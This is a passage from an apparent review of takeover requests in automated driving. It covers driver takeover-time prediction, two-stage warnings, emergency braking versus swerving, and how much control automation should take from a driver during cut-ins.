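Liang and colleagues rate the driver's gaze and the readiness of hands and feet as the best-tested predictors, since drivers must move their eyes, hands and feet to take over. They recommend adding information about the traffic where the car has it, and they consider heart rate and similar measurements optional. New cars in the European Union already carry some of the equipment. According to *Driver-Net* (2025), every new vehicle built there since July 2024 must have a drowsiness warning, and a distraction warning became mandatory in July 2026.

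Predictions of takeover time are less useful for individual drivers than their overall accuracy suggests. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a model by Deng and colleagues that reproduced the takeover times in six experiments with a typical error of 0.5 seconds. The system in *DeepTake* (2020) sorted takeover times into under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds and over 7 seconds, and was right 93 per cent of the time. But its middle category includes both a driver who needs 3 seconds and one who needs 7. If the car has 9 seconds available, the first driver would have 6 seconds left and the second only 2.

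Liang trained models on 479 individual takeovers from the Delft experiment. Thirteen personal characteristics, including age, driving style and trust in automation, explained about 1 per cent of the variation in takeover time. Adding drivers' sense of spare capacity, meaning how far they felt their abilities exceeded the demands of the situation, raised this to 14 per cent, with a typical error of 1.2 seconds. Group averages were much easier to predict, with mean takeover time falling almost linearly as spare capacity rose, but a car has to predict how long its own driver will take. Participants rated their spare capacity in a questionnaire after each takeover, whereas a car needs an estimate beforehand to time its request. Liang suggests estimating spare capacity from gaze and current activity, so that someone looking at a phone gets an earlier request than someone already watching the road.

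### When the prediction is wrong

One possible objection is that such predictions fail for the slowest drivers, who matter most. With a typical error of 1.2 seconds, roughly one driver in 20 would take at least 2 seconds longer than predicted even if the errors were symmetrical, and the long tail of slow responses makes the actual share higher. The 5-second buffer can absorb a 2-second error, leaving only 3 seconds for the manoeuvre, but it cannot absorb the error for a driver who has dozed off.

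Cameras also miss things. *When Context Dominates* points out that a driver under heavy mental strain may seem to be coping. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) adds that drivers' state changes so quickly in the first 3 seconds after a handover that models trained beforehand often face conditions that were not in their training data, and may fail when a driver behaves unusually.

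The objection is a good reason to let predictions lengthen the time budget but never shorten it below a safe minimum. A request made 3 seconds too late uses up most of the buffer, which is much worse than interrupting the driver's reading 3 seconds too early. The car can also check its prediction after making the request. If the driver has not looked at the road within 3 seconds, the car can start slowing down without waiting for the rest of the predicted time.

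In *Learning From Drivers*, Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a system that searches its records for similar past takeovers, picks the one that went best and reuses its time budget. If it finds nothing similar, it allows 4 seconds, which they call conservative. This default is too short, because a car without information about its driver should assume a slow one, and 4 seconds is less than any experimenter in the earlier review recommended. Mostafavi and colleagues take the number from UN Regulation 157, where it is the deadline for making the warning more insistent. They have not finished testing the system, so they could easily change the default.

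### Requests in two stages

When the car has a minute or more, it can first announce that a takeover is coming and later issue the command. According to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), the first stage gives drivers time to reorient themselves or information about what is about to happen, while the second is an unambiguous request to act. For the motorway exit, the car could announce the exit a minute ahead and request the takeover 30 seconds later.

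That study tested a scent released 3 seconds before a sound. Nobody can tell exactly when a scent reaches the driver, so scent is suitable for the announcement at most.

Too long an interval between the stages may waste the announcement. In an experiment cited in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds, and with 9 seconds they paid more attention to their other task. Countdowns have a similar weakness. Gomaa and colleagues showed drivers a countdown to when the automation would stop driving, and some let it run out. These drivers faced no hazard, so waiting was harmless. That also means this part of their work offers little support for their advice to use shorter budgets for hazardous events.

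### Brake, swerve or warn

With 2 seconds left, the system can brake, swerve, warn and brake together, or only warn. The table applies these options to the van 22 metres ahead. The Level 2 driver is the attentive driver from the United Nations regulation, and the Level 3 driver has been reading.

| Response | Level 2 driver | Level 3 driver |
|---|---|---|
| Automation brakes | Avoids the van at 3.4 m/s² | Avoids the van at 3.4 m/s² |
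| Automation swerves | Avoids the van if a lane is free | Avoids the van if a lane is free |
| Warning and automatic braking | Avoids the van, and the driver can add braking | Avoids the van, but the warning may startle the driver |
| Warning only | Avoids the van if the warning saves 0.1 s, otherwise hits it at about 11 km/h | Hits the van at 40 km/h |

The speeds in the bottom row are closing speeds at impact.

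Braking is the best default because it keeps the car in its own lane and makes any remaining collision milder, but swerving can be better at high closing speeds. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, note that above a certain speed, steering avoids more collisions than braking once the time to collision is below about 2 seconds. This is because the sideways distance needed does not depend on the closing speed. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² also requires a time to collision of 0.9 seconds when the closing speed is 40 km/h, but 2.8 seconds when it is 120 km/h. The response delay must be added to each of these times. Swerving therefore has no advantage over braking for the van, but a large one for a stationary car.

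A car can also swerve without turning the steering wheel much, by braking the wheels on one side harder than those on the other. In the tests in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022), combining steering with one-sided braking gave the strongest sideways movement. One-sided braking can also reduce the disturbance from a driver who is gripping the steering wheel tightly.

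At Level 2, a warning without automatic braking is a defensible but weak choice. An attentive driver may need only a few tenths of a second, and if the sensors are unreliable, a false alarm is less dangerous than false braking in dense traffic. At Level 3, a warning alone would be enough only if it saved the average driver returning from a book more than 1.6 seconds. A Level 3 car whose sensors are too unreliable for automatic braking should not be driving itself at that speed.

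### When the driver grabs the controls

*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly concludes that the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel or slams on the brakes. With switching control, the car hands over completely as soon as the driver grabs the wheel, so the jerk goes straight to the tyres. Blending control, as *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) defines it, instead combines the driver's and the automation's inputs in real time.

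Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much control the driver should have. Forty-eight people aged 20 to 30 steered a simulated car at 60 km/h, and pedestrians, deer or vehicles entered the lane about 1 second ahead. The automation then steered around the obstacle. For one group it ignored the driver's steering, for another it turned the wheel so strongly that the driver could hardly resist, and for the third it turned the wheel weakly. In a final trial, the automation either did nothing or steered into the oncoming lane for no reason.

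| Collisions | Driver ignored | Strong automation | Weak automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steers correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Automation does nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation steers into the oncoming lane | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

If we take the top and bottom rows at face value, ignoring the driver leads to fewer collisions as long as the automation's manoeuvre is wrong less than about a quarter of the time. The figure is very rough because only eight people in each group faced the wrong manoeuvre. These drivers also had their hands on the wheel and expected obstacles, unlike someone at Level 3. Still, any system fit for the road should be wrong far less often. Needless braking is usually less dangerous than swerving into oncoming traffic, so overriding the driver is easier to justify when the automation is braking.

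The car should therefore treat each kind of driver input differently. If the driver brakes harder than the automation, the car should normally add the extra braking. If the driver lifts off the brake or presses the accelerator while the gap is still shrinking, the automation should keep braking. Steering is the hardest input to handle. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the automation should steer strongly when it is confident in its assessment and weakly when it is not. *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024) applies a related idea to overtaking, with the automation taking a larger share of the steering if the driver pulls out while another vehicle is approaching from behind in the left lane.

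*Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) describes a system that takes the opposite approach. It chooses among four avoidance actions based on the distance to the obstacle, and gives way when the driver intervenes. Giving way is reasonable if the driver has been steering all along, but not if the driver was reading a second earlier.

A system must stop overriding the driver when the emergency ends. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* gives the example of a car that ignores unsafe inputs and, when it cannot find a safe enough route, stays where it is and overrides every attempt by the person to move it.

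### Ending the event without a hasty handover

In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the car requested a takeover only after it had returned to the middle of its lane. Drivers whose steering the car had ignored took no longer to resume control than the other drivers, so keeping them out of the manoeuvre did not seem to make the later handover harder.

No handover is necessary after most cut-ins. If the car needs the driver, perhaps because the driver braked hard or a sensor has failed, it should wait until the gap has stopped shrinking, then make an ordinary request with a full time budget. If a failure prevents it from driving that long, it should stop.

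Collision protection should stay on after the driver takes over. For conflicts in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, Wang and Zhou estimated a median duration of about 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter lasted more than 5 seconds. These were Level 2 drivers, most of whom had chosen to intervene, so conflicts would probably last longer with a Level 3 driver. A fixed period of protection would therefore be too short for some drivers, and it is better to keep protection on until the gap has stopped shrinking and the driver is in steady control.

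### Hazards the car has not detected

No handover policy helps with a hazard that the sensors miss, because the car can't estimate the time available and so neither requests a takeover nor brakes. The faulty data in Wang and Zhou's recordings suggest that such misses are not rare. A Level 2 driver can step in, but at Level 3 nobody may be watching the road.

Even drivers who are watching are a poor backup if they expect the car to act, as on the Gothenburg track. Bhardwaj and colleagues told their participants that the automation would always avoid the obstacle. When it did nothing, 12 of the 24 drivers hit the obstacle.

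A carmaker can reduce the problem with a separate emergency braking system that uses different sensors or software, so that both are less likely to miss the same object. The car can also slow down when its sensor data is uncertain, for example when camera and radar readings of an object ahead conflict. Lifting off the accelerator has little downside and leaves more time for the next measurement. Uber's car in Tempe did not slow down in this way.

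### Creating time before a cut-in

A car can gain time before a hazard appears by sensing farther ahead, driving more slowly and leaving a longer gap to the vehicle in front. At 120 km/h, it needs to see about 150 metres ahead to stop behind a stationary obstacle at 4 m/s². To give 11 seconds to a driver who is slow to take over, it would have to see 367 metres ahead at the same speed. With a range of 150 metres, it could provide those 11 seconds only by driving at about 50 km/h. If rain cuts the range to 100 metres, the car has to slow to about 97 km/h to stop by itself.

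Closing speed matters most when a van cuts in from the next lane. Sensing range does not help there, because the sensors can detect the van all along. When the car is passing a line of lorries travelling at 80 km/h, slowing from 120 to 100 km/h reduces the closing speed in a cut-in from 40 to 20 km/h, and the gap the automation needs from 14 to 5 metres. At the lower speed, the trip takes about half a minute longer for each kilometre of lorries passed.

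Following distance limits how close a cut-in can be. At 120 km/h, a car that stays 1 second behind the vehicle ahead leaves a gap of 33 metres. If a van 5 metres long moves into the middle of that gap, 14 metres remain, and if the van is 40 km/h slower, the automation has to brake at the full 6 m/s². With a 2-second gap, 31 metres remain and braking at 2.3 m/s² is enough.

A longer gap may also attract more cut-ins, since drivers already seem willing to pull in close ahead of automated cars. The longer gap is probably still worthwhile, because the extra cut-ins would mostly be mild.

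Even with both precautions, the car should not hand a cut-in to its driver. At 100 km/h with a 2-second gap, the van would enter 25 metres ahead at a closing speed of 20 km/h. The average driver returning from a book needs 18 metres and could just avoid the van, but a driver who takes 5 seconds needs 30 metres and would hit it.
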